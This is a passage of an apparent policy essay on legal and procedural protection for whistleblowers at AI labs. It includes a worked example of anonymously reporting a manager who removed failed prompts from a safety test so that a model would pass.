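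Reformers mainly demand strong job protection for people who want to stay. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one can prove a dismissal was retaliation, so it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) praises the burden of proof in the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but points out that the bill does not protect someone who refuses to do something unlawful. An engineer who refused to falsify a test, but had not yet reported anything, might have no claim.

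Legal protection for AI whistleblowers has unusually broad political support. LawAI notes that even libertarian-minded commentators have welcomed AI whistleblower bills, and that Jay Obernolte, who led efforts to block state AI laws, introduced the House version of the federal bill.

Giving outside evaluators a right to speak would fill another gap. Ganz and Koch write that California's legislators cut SB 53's protection for evaluation organisations at the last minute. A lab can still use a confidentiality agreement to stop an evaluator from taking a serious concern to the lab's board, a regulator or the public.

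The dispute at OpenAI shows why employees need such a right too. Koch and his co-authors recall that on 12 September 2026 Sam Altman called giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees "a great idea". Later that month OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an independent evaluator. OpenAI then dismissed the three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for such an evaluator. A written rule could list the evaluators and regulators staff may speak to about safety without permission, and the secrets they must leave out. Employees would then know what was allowed, and a company would have a clear basis for acting against real leaks.

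The reformers are right that anonymity can't be the only protection. But the law usually helps only after an employer has retaliated, and a lawsuit can take years. The law also does little for someone who is passed over for promotion or whose colleagues stop talking to them. A promise to protect named critics is hard to believe until a few of them have relied on it and kept their jobs. Until then, staff need a way to report that doesn't depend on that promise.

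### One report from a team of eight

The designs work better together than separately. Suppose a lab with 3,000 employees has five evaluation teams of eight people each. On one team, a manager removed 40 failed prompts from a safety test, and the model then passed. All eight members know about it, and one of them, an engineer, has already objected in a meeting. Her report could go as follows:

1. From her own device at home, she contacts an outside law office that the lab funds but doesn't control. She proves that she is one of the lab's 3,000 employees, without revealing her team.
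2. She fills in a form with fixed choices and adds an explanation that only her lawyer reads.
3. The lawyer asks who else knew each fact, and leaves out her objection in the meeting because it would point straight to her.
4. The lawyer holds the report for two weeks in case a colleague makes a matching one. If each of the other seven has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance of a match is 52%. If nobody does, or the launch is too close to wait, she decides whether to go ahead alone.
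5. The lawyer writes to the lab's intake office that someone may have changed a safety test to produce a pass. The letter asks for the original and final versions of recent tests from all five teams.
6. The intake office collects the files without telling the security team or the evaluation managers why. The company's rules forbid anyone to look for the author, and an auditor reviews searches by its internal AI tools.
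7. The lawyer keeps a dated copy of the report with her name on it, in case she ever needs to prove that she made it.

The table shows how likely the manager would be to identify her in different circumstances, using the same formula as before. It assumes that her writing style would give a likelihood ratio of 20, and that her objection in the meeting makes the manager consider her five times as likely as anyone else to have reported him.

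| What the manager knows | Candidate pool | Ratio | Probability that she is the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her original text, but not her objection | 8 | 20 | 74% |
| A restated report about his team's test | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| The same, and he remembers her objection | 8 | 5 | 42% |
| A request to all five teams | 40 | 1 | 3% |
| The same, and he remembers her objection | 40 | 5 | 11% |

Restating the report removes the evidence from her writing style, and sending the request to all five teams hides which team prompted it. But the manager knows what he did, so once investigators ask about the 40 missing prompts, he can guess that the report came from his own team, and the probability rises from 11% to 42%.

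By then the investigators have the two versions of the test, so the case no longer depends on her word. The manager may still suspect her and try to move her off the team. If he does, she can use the lawyer's dated copy to show that she reported him before that, and the audit log may show whether he searched for her.
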